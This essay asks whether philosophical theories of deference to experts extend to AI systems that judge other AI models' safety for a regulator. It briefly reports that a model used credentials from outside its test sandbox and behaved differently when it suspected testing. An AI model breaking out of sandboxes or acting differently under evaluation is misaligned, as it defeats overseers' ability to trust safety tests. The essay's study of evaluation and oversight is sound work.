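# Whether democratic theories of legitimate deference to experts extend to AI assessors

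## What an AI assessor is and what deferring to one involves

Democratic governments rely on experts whose work they cannot check. A health minister approves a vaccine on the advice of toxicologists and statisticians, and the voters who judge the minister usually know even less about vaccines than she does. Political philosophers have asked when such reliance is rational and, separately, when a government may rightly bind people by decisions based on it. Their theories mostly assume that the expert is a person or a group of people. But AI systems now evaluate other AI systems, and a government may have to base an important decision on a judgment that no human made.

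An AI assessor is an AI system whose output people use as a judgment about the safety or capability of another AI system, called the assessed system. The definition depends on use, so a general-purpose chatbot becomes an AI assessor when somebody has it grade another model's answers and then acts on the grades. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that screen job applicants, points out that changing the prompts, the interface or the screening rules can alter the behaviour on which an earlier decision to deploy the system rested. Reliability is therefore a property of a particular configuration, meaning a model together with its instructions, its tools and the material it receives. The AI auditors in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), which examined tools in which AI agents help people look for a system's failures, had those agents to evaluate as well as the original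 system. They wanted to know whether the agent that wrote the test scenarios reflected current attack techniques, and how reliable the agent that detected failures was.

### The regulator's example

Suppose a law forbids the release of a powerful AI model without a regulator's consent. A developer applies and submits transcripts of the model's behaviour in thousands of test situations, measurements of its internal states, and a long technical argument from this evidence to a conclusion about risk. None of the regulator's officials can follow the argument. The regulator gives the file to an AI assessor, which reports that the risk is acceptable.

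Officials also face evidence that is hard to interpret, not just a large volume of it. Before the developer Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic concedes makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Any official can see that the rate fell, but it takes specialists to judge how much of the fall reflects better conduct and how much reflects recognition of the test,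 and they may well disagree.

The sentence "the risk is acceptable" also combines two judgments, an estimate of how probable various harms are and a view about how much harm a society should tolerate in return for the model's benefits. In *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Worsnip insists on separating descriptive questions from normative ones. An epidemiologist knows how a virus spreads but has no special expertise in weighing infections against the damage to a child's schooling, and an epidemiologist who claims authority over that weighing commits what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. An AI assessor that reports only probabilities is answering a descriptive question. If it also calls the risk acceptable, it has applied a standard of acceptability, and it matters a good deal where that standard came from. Parliament may have set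 the standard and the agency may have written it into the assessor's instructions, or it may be a by-product of training that nobody chose.

### Believing the report, weighing it, being bound by it

To defer is to believe or act on another's judgment because it is theirs, without checking the reasons for it. An official who worked through the transcripts and reached the assessor's conclusion would agree with the assessor without deferring to it. The officials in the example cannot work through the transcripts themselves, so the most they can hope for is what the philosopher John Hardwig called epistemic dependence: having good reason to think that someone else has good reasons for a claim, without having those reasons oneself.

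"Believe or act on" can describe several kinds of deference. The regulator might simply believe the report, in which case the AI assessor is an adviser. Its report changes what the officials think about the risk, and they decide what to do. Believing the report does not settle that decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that the officials begin with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous, and that the assessor gives the right verdict nine times in ten, on dangerous and safe models alike. After a favourable report, the probability of danger falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or about 2.7%. The officials now believe the report, but if they also think that releasing a dangerous model would be fifty times as bad as holding back a safe one, they should still refuse, because the expected loss from release (0.027 × 50, or 1.35) is larger than the expected loss from refusal (just under 1).

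*Deference done better*, a paper in formal epistemology, ties belief to decision more closely than this. On its account, deferring to someone involves preferring to make any decision with their opinions in place of one's own. But the relevant opinions are about matters of fact, so officials who defer in this sense can use the assessor's probability in the calculation and keep their own factor of fifty.

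The regulator might instead give the report a set weight in its decision. For example, a rule might clear a model for release after a favourable report unless somebody produces good evidence against it. The AI assessor's report then creates a presumption, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who objects, such as a rival firm or a university laboratory. The officials need not find the report convincing. If objectors could rebut the presumption only by running their own tests on the model, and the developer will not let them, the presumption is close to a final decision.

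Finally, the law might bind the regulator to the report, requiring it to permit release if the report is favourable and refuse if it is not. The AI assessor then makes the decision, even if an official signs it. Officials who disbelieve the report must still act on it, which they can do without contradiction. The philosophers Pearlman and Williams, writing about marginalized people's testimony on harms they have suffered, distinguish epistemic deference from actional deference, and argue that a listener who fails to believe such testimony may still have a duty to act in accordance with it.

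Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, gave an influential account of what it means for a judgment to be binding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains it, an authority claims to create pre-emptive reasons, which replace some of a person's existing reasons rather than adding to them. A teacher who sets homework, for example, expects students to do it because she said so. An effective authority gets people to treat its instructions as pre-emptive reasons, while a legitimate one actually has the power to change what they have reason to do. An AI assessor acting as the decider would therefore need the right to make the final decision as well as a good estimate of the risk. Inferring that right from the quality of the estimate commits what David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy.

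This is why the theories of deference give different answers for different roles. Whether to believe an adviser depends on the evidence that it is reliable. If an assessment is presumed correct unless someone proves otherwise, it also matters whether the people who carry that burden of proof could ever meet it. Letting the assessor make the decision raises the further problem of political authority. The hiring audit is a practical example. An employer may let a model assess qualifications while keeping the selection rules and the approval of exceptions elsewhere, and *Can AI Judge You?* holds that any broader delegation would require evidence suited to the added responsibilities. A record of accurate risk estimates supports using a system as an adviser, but it is not yet evidence that the system should decide borderline cases.

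The roles of adviser and decider are harder to separate in practice, though. Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer and Linda Zagzebski, hold that a layperson should set aside her own judgment entirely on matters where she lacks expertise and can identify the experts. Worsnip doubts that this is always true but finds it plausible when the layperson falls below some threshold of competence to assess the evidence, because her own judgment is then likely only to make things worse. The officials in the example are stipulated to fall below that threshold. A regulator that legally treats the AI assessor as an adviser may therefore be rational to adopt every estimate it produces. The officials would then contribute only the factor of fifty, which reflects their view of how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the word "acceptable" in the report already includes that view, the officials contribute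 nothing, and the assessor is effectively making the decision even though it is still legally an adviser.

### Legitimacy, correctness and acceptance

Legitimacy is the moral standing to make decisions that bind others. *Legitimacy*, in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, applies the idea to any organization that governs, including states, international agencies and municipalities, so it also covers a regulator of AI models. Some philosophers base this standing on how a body makes its decisions, some on the quality of the decisions, and many on both.

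Legitimacy, whatever its source, is different from being right. John Rawls held that political institutions can be legitimate but unjust, because legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice. A legitimate decision can also be wrong about the facts. If the regulator has proper authority, follows a fair procedure and licenses a model that later does serious harm, it has made a mistake within its powers. Conversely, if an official with no authority over AI models reads a flawless assessment and purports to license a model's release, she is right about the risk, but nobody has any reason to treat her letter as a licence.

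Public acceptance of a power is different from its justification. The sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate when the people living under it have faith in it. Philosophical theories of deference mostly need the normative sense of legitimacy, in which a power is legitimate if it is justified. A public might accept the rulings of a regulator whose AI assessor the developer had secretly tuned to favour its own models, but that acceptance would not make the regulator's power any more justified. The two senses are connected in the political theorist David Beetham's view that a power relationship is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of the people involved. But they require different evidence. Worsnip, Lane and Napolitano's *Authority or Autonomy?* distinguishes the conditions under which people ought to defer to experts from those under which they are willing to,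 and notes that little work has joined the two. An experiment on trust in AI assessors bears directly on willingness, but it bears on legitimacy only with a further argument, for instance that a right of appeal is worth little if nobody uses it.

### The official and the citizen

An official who defers to an AI assessor is deciding for other people, so she owes them reasons. She can seek better ones by demanding more of the evidence, questioning the people who run the assessor, or commissioning a second assessment. A citizen has none of these powers. He also defers less directly, because he takes the official's word that relying on the assessor was justified.

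Even when the assessors are human, there can be a wide gap between the evidence they see and what the public can check, as a case from November 2026 shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).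 In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check, but defended them by arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. METR's staff saw the redacted evidence, and a regulator with the right powers could demand to see it, but readers of the published report have no way to do so.

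Deference by citizens also creates a political problem. Han van Wietmarschen argues that some forms of it conflict with the ideal that citizens should have equal opportunity to influence political outcomes. Worsnip compares a society of automatic deference with a totalitarian state that has genuinely persuaded its people that everything it does is wise. Such a state could hold free elections, but they would fall short of democracy because the votes would not express the citizens' own values and preferences. Something similar could happen on a small scale with the regulator. Voters are supposed to check its decisions, but if they take their opinion of a release straight from the AI assessor's report, they provide no check beyond the report itself.

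### Why the question arises now

Developers credit their models with work that few officials could evaluate. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Anthropic says that the models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or put it into a form that a computer can check. AI systems already do some of the evaluating as well. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the basis of an automated behavioral audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model scored audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2 from 1 to 10 on whether Mythos 5.2 had privately treated the situation as a test and let that shape what it did, and that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher.

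A regulator with power over releases remains hypothetical in the United States. Bills in Congress would require evaluations before deployment and independent audits, but Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none has become law. The proposals give assessors different roles. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a non-binding state plan of 16 November under which licensed private verifiers would act as advisers, testing models and giving regulators their unredacted findings, while state officials could halt a model, subject to court review. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asks for legislation on testing and auditing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to the summary in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the testers could be government agencies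 or authorized third parties with the power to block a model whose risk is unacceptable, which would make even a third party a decider. In both schemes the assessors are organizations, but an organization with thousands of transcripts to read has an obvious motive to give the reading to an AI system, whose findings would then carry whatever force the law gives to the organization's.

### What has to carry over

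The theories of deference set conditions for human experts. Experts must have a track record of judgments that can be compared with what turned out to be true. They must be independent of the party they judge and make their grounds and methods public. Their judgments must be contestable, meaning that those affected can have them reconsidered by someone able to change them. Many theories also require experts to answer to a body that can impose consequences. The question is which of these conditions apply to AI assessors unchanged, which need changing, and which fail to carry over.

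A condition carries over if an AI assessor can meet it in the way a human expert does, for example by having its past verdicts scored against known outcomes. It needs changing if the old wording would miss something. Independence rules for human experts, for example, mainly cover money and careers, but an AI assessor with no financial interest might still share blind spots with an assessed system that learned from the same data. A condition fails if nothing an AI assessor could do would satisfy it, and then either a person has to satisfy it on the assessor's behalf or the deference is not legitimate. The answer may also vary with the role, since an AI assessor may meet a condition well enough to advise the regulator but not well enough to bind it.

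## When it is rational to believe an expert one cannot check

If the officials in the regulator's example believe the AI assessor's report, they do so without evidence of their own. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that such a belief can still be rational. He began with beliefs of his own for which he lacked the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all, because there is too much of it and much of it takes long training to understand.

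### Hardwig's argument

Suppose a person A has evidence for some proposition p, and a person B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig claims that B then has good reasons to believe p as well. These reasons are odd because they concern A. B has evidence that A carried out the inquiry needed to find out about p, but learning this does not strengthen the case for p. Hardwig concedes in a footnote that someone with a wider notion of evidence might disagree, and says that most of his argument needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's.

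B's ability to check A may be limited in four ways. He has not carried out the inquiry himself. He is not competent to do so and perhaps never could be, as Hardwig suspected of himself and relativity physics. He cannot judge the merits of the evidence that A's inquiry produced. He may not even understand that evidence or see how it supports p. Hardwig thinks B's belief can be rational even if all four limits apply to him, as they do to the regulator's officials. Otherwise, people in a complex culture would become less rational as its knowledge grew, because each of them would hold more beliefs whose evidence lay with somebody else. This is a good argument that some unchecked beliefs are rational, but it gives B no way to identify which ones.

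Hardwig argues that it is sometimes rational to refuse to follow Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself. A talented person could escape dependence on any particular expert by learning the subject, but someone who tried to do this for every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs about nearly all of them. The layperson may still raise objections. But only people with the relevant expertise can tell whether an objection is any good, so the layperson may have to accept that it fails even while it still seems good to him. This comes close to treating the expert's judgment as pre-emptive, in Raz's sense.

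Hardwig allows that a layperson can rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such personal objections matter more coming from laypeople than from other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly. If the experts are divided, the layperson should suspend belief or admit that he is choosing on some nonrational basis.

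B can ask another physician, C, which cardiologist is best. If C recommends A, B has better reason to trust what A tells him, but he now relies on C as well as on A. A regulator that hires a consultancy to vet its AI assessor is in the same position. The vetting may well give its officials better reason to trust the assessor, but they now also rely on a consultancy whose work they probably can't check either.

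### A chain that ends in a machine

Hardwig holds that the chain of appeals, however long, must end with someone who has the evidence for p, since nobody can establish p just by finding out what other people believe about it. This is already complicated when everyone in the chain is human, as in his example of a physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and physicists then examined millions of pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was reached. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence, or the knower is the whole community, whose members have the evidence between them.

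Suppose the citizen relies on the official, the official relies on an AI assessor, and the chain stops there. Hardwig was writing about people, so his argument leaves open whether such a chain ends with someone who has the evidence.

One could treat the AI assessor as an instrument. A thermometer has no evidence about the temperature, but its reading is evidence for anyone who knows that the thermometer is accurate. The physicists used computers in this way. On this view, the chain ends with the people who tested the assessor, whose evidence is a record showing that most of the models it rated safe were safe. Nobody in the chain needs to know what makes this particular model safe. The comparison also gives some reason to doubt Hardwig's view that B's reasons are not evidence for p, because the word of a human expert with a good record seems to be evidence in the same way that a thermometer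 reading is.

Alternatively, the AI assessor might itself have the evidence. It received all the transcripts, and its verdict may depend on what is in them. Grundmann's *Experts* gives a reason to doubt that having evidence also requires understanding it. The mathematician Ramanujan found correct solutions to hard problems without proofs. Grundmann counts him as an expert who lacked understanding, and thinks lay mathematicians should have deferred to him. On Grundmann's definition, an expert has more evidence than most people, reasons better from it, and is competent enough as a result. Lack of understanding would therefore not disqualify a machine as an expert, although Grundmann has human experts in mind.

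Another of Grundmann's cases is more worrying for the regulator. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who instantly answers any question Max puts to him. Max can therefore answer almost any mathematical question correctly, but he is not an expert, because he only passes on what Andrew tells him. An AI assessor could be in Max's position. The developer's file includes a long argument that the model is safe, and an assessor that merely restates the argument's conclusion is passing on the developer's opinion. The regulator would then be relying on the party it was trying to check. Officials could test for this without understanding the argument, by having someone replace the transcripts with much worse ones, leaving the developer's argument unchanged, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

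### Goldman's novice and the two experts

Hardwig requires B to have good reasons for trusting A but says little about how B could get them, and in a later paper he described such trust as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected that this seems to imply that a layperson can't be rationally justified in trusting an expert at all. He argued that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have his own reasons for thinking that the expert's are good. Suppose you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe him, but you lose it if you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold, even though the blindfold is no evidence about the traffic itself. Goldman's point supplements Hardwig's 1985 paper more than it refutes it, because Hardwig's formula already requires B to have reasons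 of this kind.

Goldman concentrates on a novice who hears two putative experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none he trusts, so he can't judge the experts against his own views, as a scientist might judge a colleague. Much of what the experts say is esoteric, meaning that he can't tell whether it is true, but he can check their exoteric statements. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might help the novice choose: the arguments the two experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two by "meta-experts" (experts on who is an expert), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

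The novice usually can't assess the experts' arguments, since their premises are esoteric, but he can watch the experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a sign of expertise, but warns that a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much. This warning applies even more to a language model, whose replies are fluent whether or not they are correct.

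Appraisals by meta-experts include degrees and professional accreditation. Goldman treats these as a form of agreement, because the people who award them are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. On experts' interests, he cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of research sponsored by nonprofit organizations but only 5% of research sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove that money distorted anyone's judgment, since companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs, but a novice would still be sensible to ask who paid for the research. A bias that runs through a whole discipline is harder for a novice to notice, because every expert he consults may share it.

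Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source. A novice cannot judge an expert's esoteric claims when they are made, but some of them become exoteric later, and he can then check whether the expert was right. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone standing in the street there will know. Likewise, a car owner who cannot repair an engine can tell that it runs after the mechanic has worked on it. A person who is repeatedly right about such things, especially when there were many possible wrong answers, must have some knowledge or method that the novice lacks. Verified experts can then vouch for the people they train. Goldman describes his results as "a cause for neither elation nor gloom," and admits that a juror has no chance to collect such records on the witnesses in front of him.

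### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman shows that when several experts share a verdict, how much more we should trust it depends on how they came to agree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from them.

The mathematics uses likelihood ratios. Let X stand for the event that one AI assessor reports that a model is safe. How far the report should move the officials depends on how much likelier it is if the model really is safe:

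P(X | safe) / P(X | dangerous)

If a second assessor also gives a favourable report, Y, the ratio for the two reports together is:

[P(X | safe) × P(Y | X, safe)] / [P(X | dangerous) × P(Y | X, dangerous)]

The second report affects the ratio only through the two terms containing Y. If Y always follows X, both terms equal 1 and the ratio does not change. The terms also cancel if Y repeats X's favourable verdict 80% of the time whether the model is safe or dangerous, because both are then 0.8. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector. Y's report adds evidence of safety only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

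On the regulator's invented figures, the first assessor's favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, which raises the odds of safety from 4:1 to 36:1. That leaves a 2.7% probability of danger, which is too high because the officials' factor of fifty means that they should release the model only if the probability is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. They therefore commission a second assessor, which also reports that the model is safe.

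| Second assessor | P(Y given X, safe) | P(Y given X, dangerous) | Combined ratio | Probability of danger | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the first | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2.7% | Refuse |
| Repeats the first 80% of the time, whatever the truth | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 2.7% | Refuse |
| Catches some of the first one's errors | 0.95 | 0.6 | 14.25 | 1.7% | Release |
| Errs independently of the first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 81 | 0.3% | Release |

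The assessors in the top and bottom rows could both be right nine times in ten, even though one justifies releasing the model and the other adds nothing. The officials therefore need to know how the second assessor behaves on cases the first one gets wrong.

Goldman describes two ways in which a second expert's opinion can be independent enough to count as further evidence. The second expert may reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or may check the first expert's reasons for flaws the first never considered and agree only after finding none that hold up. The philosopher John Pollock, commenting on the paper, suggested that novices who know nothing about a connection between two experts may assume there is none. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field so often take their views from the same third party. His caution seems right for AI assessors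 too, since they may have learned from the same data. Researchers can measure how often such systems make the same mistakes. Goldman also concludes that a small group of reliable and independent experts can outweigh a larger group that mostly follows its leaders.

### Anderson's criteria for citizens

A citizen has less time than a regulator and can't commission anything. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argued that citizens can nevertheless judge whom to trust on scientific questions. She was responding to an apparent conflict between basing public policy on good science and keeping it democratically legitimate. She thinks that if citizens can reliably judge which scientists are trustworthy and whether those scientists agree, their inability to follow the science does not make the policy undemocratic. Her criteria for making these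 judgments are meant for someone with a high school education and access to the web.

The citizen first asks how expert the person is. Anderson ranks laypeople lowest, followed by people with a science degree, scientists from other fields (higher if they have relevant skills, such as statisticians), scientists trained in the field, those who actively publish in it, those whose findings other experts use, and finally the field's leaders. The citizen then looks for signs of dishonesty, including conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective use of data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

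Anderson's third test is epistemic responsibility, which means answering to other inquirers. People fail it if they avoid peer review, refuse without good reason to share their data, or keep repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it. In her example, an evolution denialist says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denialist repeats his claim. A layperson who knows nothing about whales can see that he has not answered the palaeontologist. If he had said that two of the animals on the list were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but he would have given the right kind of reply.

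Once citizens know whom to trust, they should check whether those experts agree, using reviews of the literature, surveys of experts, or statements from bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Anderson advises them to suspend judgment until there is a consensus. She tries her method on climate change, starting from the first results of a web search. These led her to a survey of scientific papers, of which 75% endorsed or took for granted that humans are changing the climate, 25% took no position and none rejected the theory. She claims that citizens are able to reason in this way, but grants that many Americans do not, and blames irresponsible media, politically segregated social circles and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings are unwelcome.

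Much of the ladder does not fit an AI assessor, which has no doctorate or prizes, though it could apply to the people who built and tested the system. The test of dialogue is easier to apply, but a language model can probably pass it too easily, because it rarely just repeats itself when challenged and is best at producing replies of the right form.

### Does judging experts take expertise?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use these criteria in the way Goldman and Anderson intend. He agrees that the criteria pick out features of good experts and that people do use them. But applying them well in a serious dispute, he argues, takes the knowledge that the novice lacks. A skilled industry advocate will usually out-argue a genuine scientist who has no gift for debate. Agreement among experts counts only if it is suitably independent,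 but scientists constantly depend on one another, and only someone who knows the field can tell healthy dependence from groupthink. Each side can accuse the other of financial bias. Credentials don't settle the matter either, since Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, lent his name to what Levy calls the merchants of doubt.

Levy argues that track records are no exception. In the disputes that matter, experts also disagree about what counts as success, whereas any user can tell when ChatGPT is working and when it is producing nonsense. Researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected death rates, even though deaths are among the easier outcomes to count. Levy adds that if a record were plain enough for a novice to read, people would already have used it to settle the dispute. He compares novices who judge such questions to experts who make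 judgments outside their own field. He concludes that the criteria only extend trust from sources people already trust to new ones, so they will help people whose existing sources are reliable and lead others further astray.

A 2019 German television debate offers a partial test. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, and an epidemiologist discussed whether nitrogen oxides from traffic were harmful at levels below the legal limit. According to Grundmann, Köhler was quick and had common sense on his side, while the epidemiologist argued awkwardly and cited numbers. Both were professors, and the audience was left confused. But viewers could have learned from Wikipedia that the epidemiologist was a recognized researcher on the subject, that Köhler had never done research on it, and that most scientists in the field disagreed with him. Judging the debate itself would have misled a viewer, as Levy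 predicts, but comparing the speakers' standing would have helped, even for someone who knew nothing about lung disease.

The case is limited evidence against Levy because Grundmann chose it already knowing which side he thought was right, and nobody measured whether viewers who looked the men up chose better. Grundmann also accepts that agreement among experts is useless to someone who doesn't yet know who the experts are. He proposes starting with trust in science as an institution that normally selects competent people, and withdrawing that trust on discovering fraud or the suppression of dissent. Levy could reply that this is his own conclusion, since a viewer who distrusts scientific institutions would get nothing from the Wikipedia page.

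Levy's scepticism is more convincing for long public disputes than for the regulator's case. When a dispute has lasted for years, the easy tests have usually failed to settle it, but an AI assessor may be so new that nobody has tried them. The officials can also have someone build models with known hidden faults and then count how many the assessor finds. They would still have to trust whoever built the models, but the builders know which faults they planted, and the officials can understand the count without understanding the assessor. It may take an expert to weigh the subtle pressures on two groups of climate scientists, but the officials need no expertise to see a conflict of interest if the developer paid for the assessor and could adjust its instructions.

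Even a fully visible track record can mislead. Huang, in *Track Records*, simulated scientists trying to estimate the bias of a coin. Each scientist tossed the coin once per round, updated her beliefs with some error, and could see exactly how well everyone's past predictions had done. In one version, the scientists ranked each other by track record but formed their beliefs alone. In the other, they also averaged in the beliefs of the top-ranked members. On average across 600 runs of 100 rounds each, the scientists who listened to top performers ended up less accurate, and high standing became a much weaker sign of accuracy. Some scientists had done well early on by luck and others moved towards their views. Once everyone believed nearly the same thing, their records no longer showed who was better. Waiting 50 rounds before listening to anyone helped a great deal, while having half the scientists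 pick their informants at random helped less.

Huang's scientists both judge and imitate each other, unlike officials who compare finished products. A related model by Bruner and Holman, in which trust builds slowly, gave more hopeful results. But early luck is a problem for the officials too. An assessor that is right only 70% of the time will get at least nine out of ten test cases right about 15% of the time, so if twenty such assessors take a ten-case test, about three will look excellent. With a hundred cases, the chance that any of the twenty scores 90% or more is below one in ten thousand. Imitation could also matter if companies train new assessors to match the verdicts of the top-ranked one.

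### What the regulator would have to find out

Applied to the regulator's file, Goldman's five sources become questions that somebody could try to answer with evidence.

The officials can't judge the arguments the assessor gives for its verdict, but they would want to know whether those arguments are connected with the verdict at all. If the assessor would argue just as persuasively for the opposite conclusion, the officials learn nothing from its arguments. They would also want to know whether a confident objection can make it abandon a correct verdict, and whether it can be led to a wrong one by the way the developer writes.

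When other assessors agree with an AI assessor, the value of their agreement depends on how often they also agree with it in cases where it is known to be wrong, and on whether they share training data, a developer or instructions with it or with the assessed system. Without this information, five favourable reports may be no stronger evidence than one.

The meta-experts would be whoever tested and certified the AI assessor. Did they test the configuration that the regulator is using, or an earlier one? Did they mark the results against known correct answers, or rely on another AI system to mark them?

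To judge the interests behind the assessor, the officials need to know who built it, who pays for it and who can change it. They also need to know about biases nobody intended, such as a tendency to favour models that resemble the assessor or text written in its own style.

The track record raises the hardest questions. An assessor that calls every model safe will be right 80% of the time if 80% of models are safe, so the officials need its error rate on dangerous models separately. They also need to know where the correct answers used to score it came from. If the regulator blocks every model that receives an unfavourable report, nobody will find out which of those models would have been harmless, and a model that has done no harm after a year on the market may still be dangerous. Testing the assessor on planted faults avoids both problems, but only if a planted fault is about as hard to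 find as one that arose by itself in a more capable model.

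## Why knowing better does not by itself give a right to decide

Suppose the tests on planted faults go well, and the AI assessor judges risk more accurately than any official. The regulator then has good reason to believe its reports, but this does not by itself give the assessor a right to decide. The argument for letting it decide is that an official who overrules it will usually be making a mistake. On a larger scale, the same reasoning leads to epistocracy, or rule by those who know more or are more likely to decide correctly. Plato wanted philosophers to govern, and John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated citizens extra votes.

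### The argument for epistocracy

Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets out the argument in four steps:

1. Answers to political questions can be true or false.
2. Only a small elite knows the true ones.
3. If such answers can be true or false, the people who know the true ones should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

Some democrats deny step 1 and treat political opinions as matters of taste. But if no policy were better than any other, it would be hard to make sense of how people criticize politicians and choose between candidates, as Viehoff points out in *Authority and Expertise* (2016). Others deny step 2 and claim that everyone knows the answers equally well, which is hard to believe in any field that takes study. Both steps look strong for questions about AI models. Whether a given model would help someone make a nerve agent has a true answer, and some people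 and systems are much better than others at finding it.

Estlund accepts the first two steps for the sake of argument but rejects step 3 as an instance of the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that an expert may well be correct about what to do, but asks "what makes you boss?"

Estlund's objection depends on an assumption he makes in *Why Not Epistocracy?* that political authority must be justifiable to the people under it in terms that are beyond "qualified" objection. A qualified objection can still be mistaken. Someone who denies that the pope has special moral knowledge might be wrong, but she is neither crazy nor vicious, so a government cannot base its authority over her on the pope's wisdom. A man who objects to a constitution because it fails to make him king, or because it gives too much power to the fairies, does not have a qualified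 objection. Estlund offers no general rule for deciding which objections qualify. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applied the idea to giving economists or college graduates more votes. He thought the proposal failed because some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups have superior judgment, and he took no position on whether there is strong reason to doubt it.

### The worry about hidden bias

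Education is the hardest case for Estlund. Nearly everyone agrees that a population will govern itself better, other things equal, if more of its members can read, know some history and understand their constitution. This seems to support Mill's proposal to give educated people more votes. Aristotle had objected to rule by a wise few because even the wisest person would usually decide better with the help of the next wisest. Mill's scheme meets this objection by giving everyone at least one vote.

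Estlund replies that the educated may also share something that makes their judgment worse. If the people who sought education happened to be more racist than everyone else, their racism might cancel out the benefits of their schooling. Mill's defenders could try to correct this by giving the extra votes to a sample of educated people that matches the population in race, class and gender. A critic could still suspect that the sample contains more racists than average, which nobody could realistically test. She could also suspect a bias that nobody has thought of. Estlund imagines that the educated might be more sexually frustrated and therefore govern like Puritans. The critic's suspicion only has to be free of craziness and ill will, and she does not have to show that the bias exists. Estlund thinks such suspicions often meet this standard, given how privileged groups have ruled in the past.

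According to Landa and Pevnick (2019), most democratic theorists reject epistocracy because of this worry about bias and because reasonable people disagree about who knows best. But the worry about bias requires so little evidence that it may count against equal voting too. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that the majority might be prejudiced against some minority in ways that nobody has measured. Any society that votes must do so equally or unequally, so an objection that applies to both gives no reason to prefer either. Education might also go together with traits that improve judgment, such as less racial prejudice. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015), likewise argues that objections like Estlund's would rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* holds that some forms of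 epistocracy escape the worry about bias entirely, and that the case against the others relies on doubtful empirical assumptions.

Estlund has a partial answer, because he concedes that claims about who judges best cannot justify equal voting either. Its defenders would have to appeal to something else, such as fair procedure or equal respect. The regulator's officials can defend their right to decide in this way, because an elected parliament gave it to them and they need not claim to be wiser than anyone. An AI assessor whose only claim to decide is its accuracy has no such defence.

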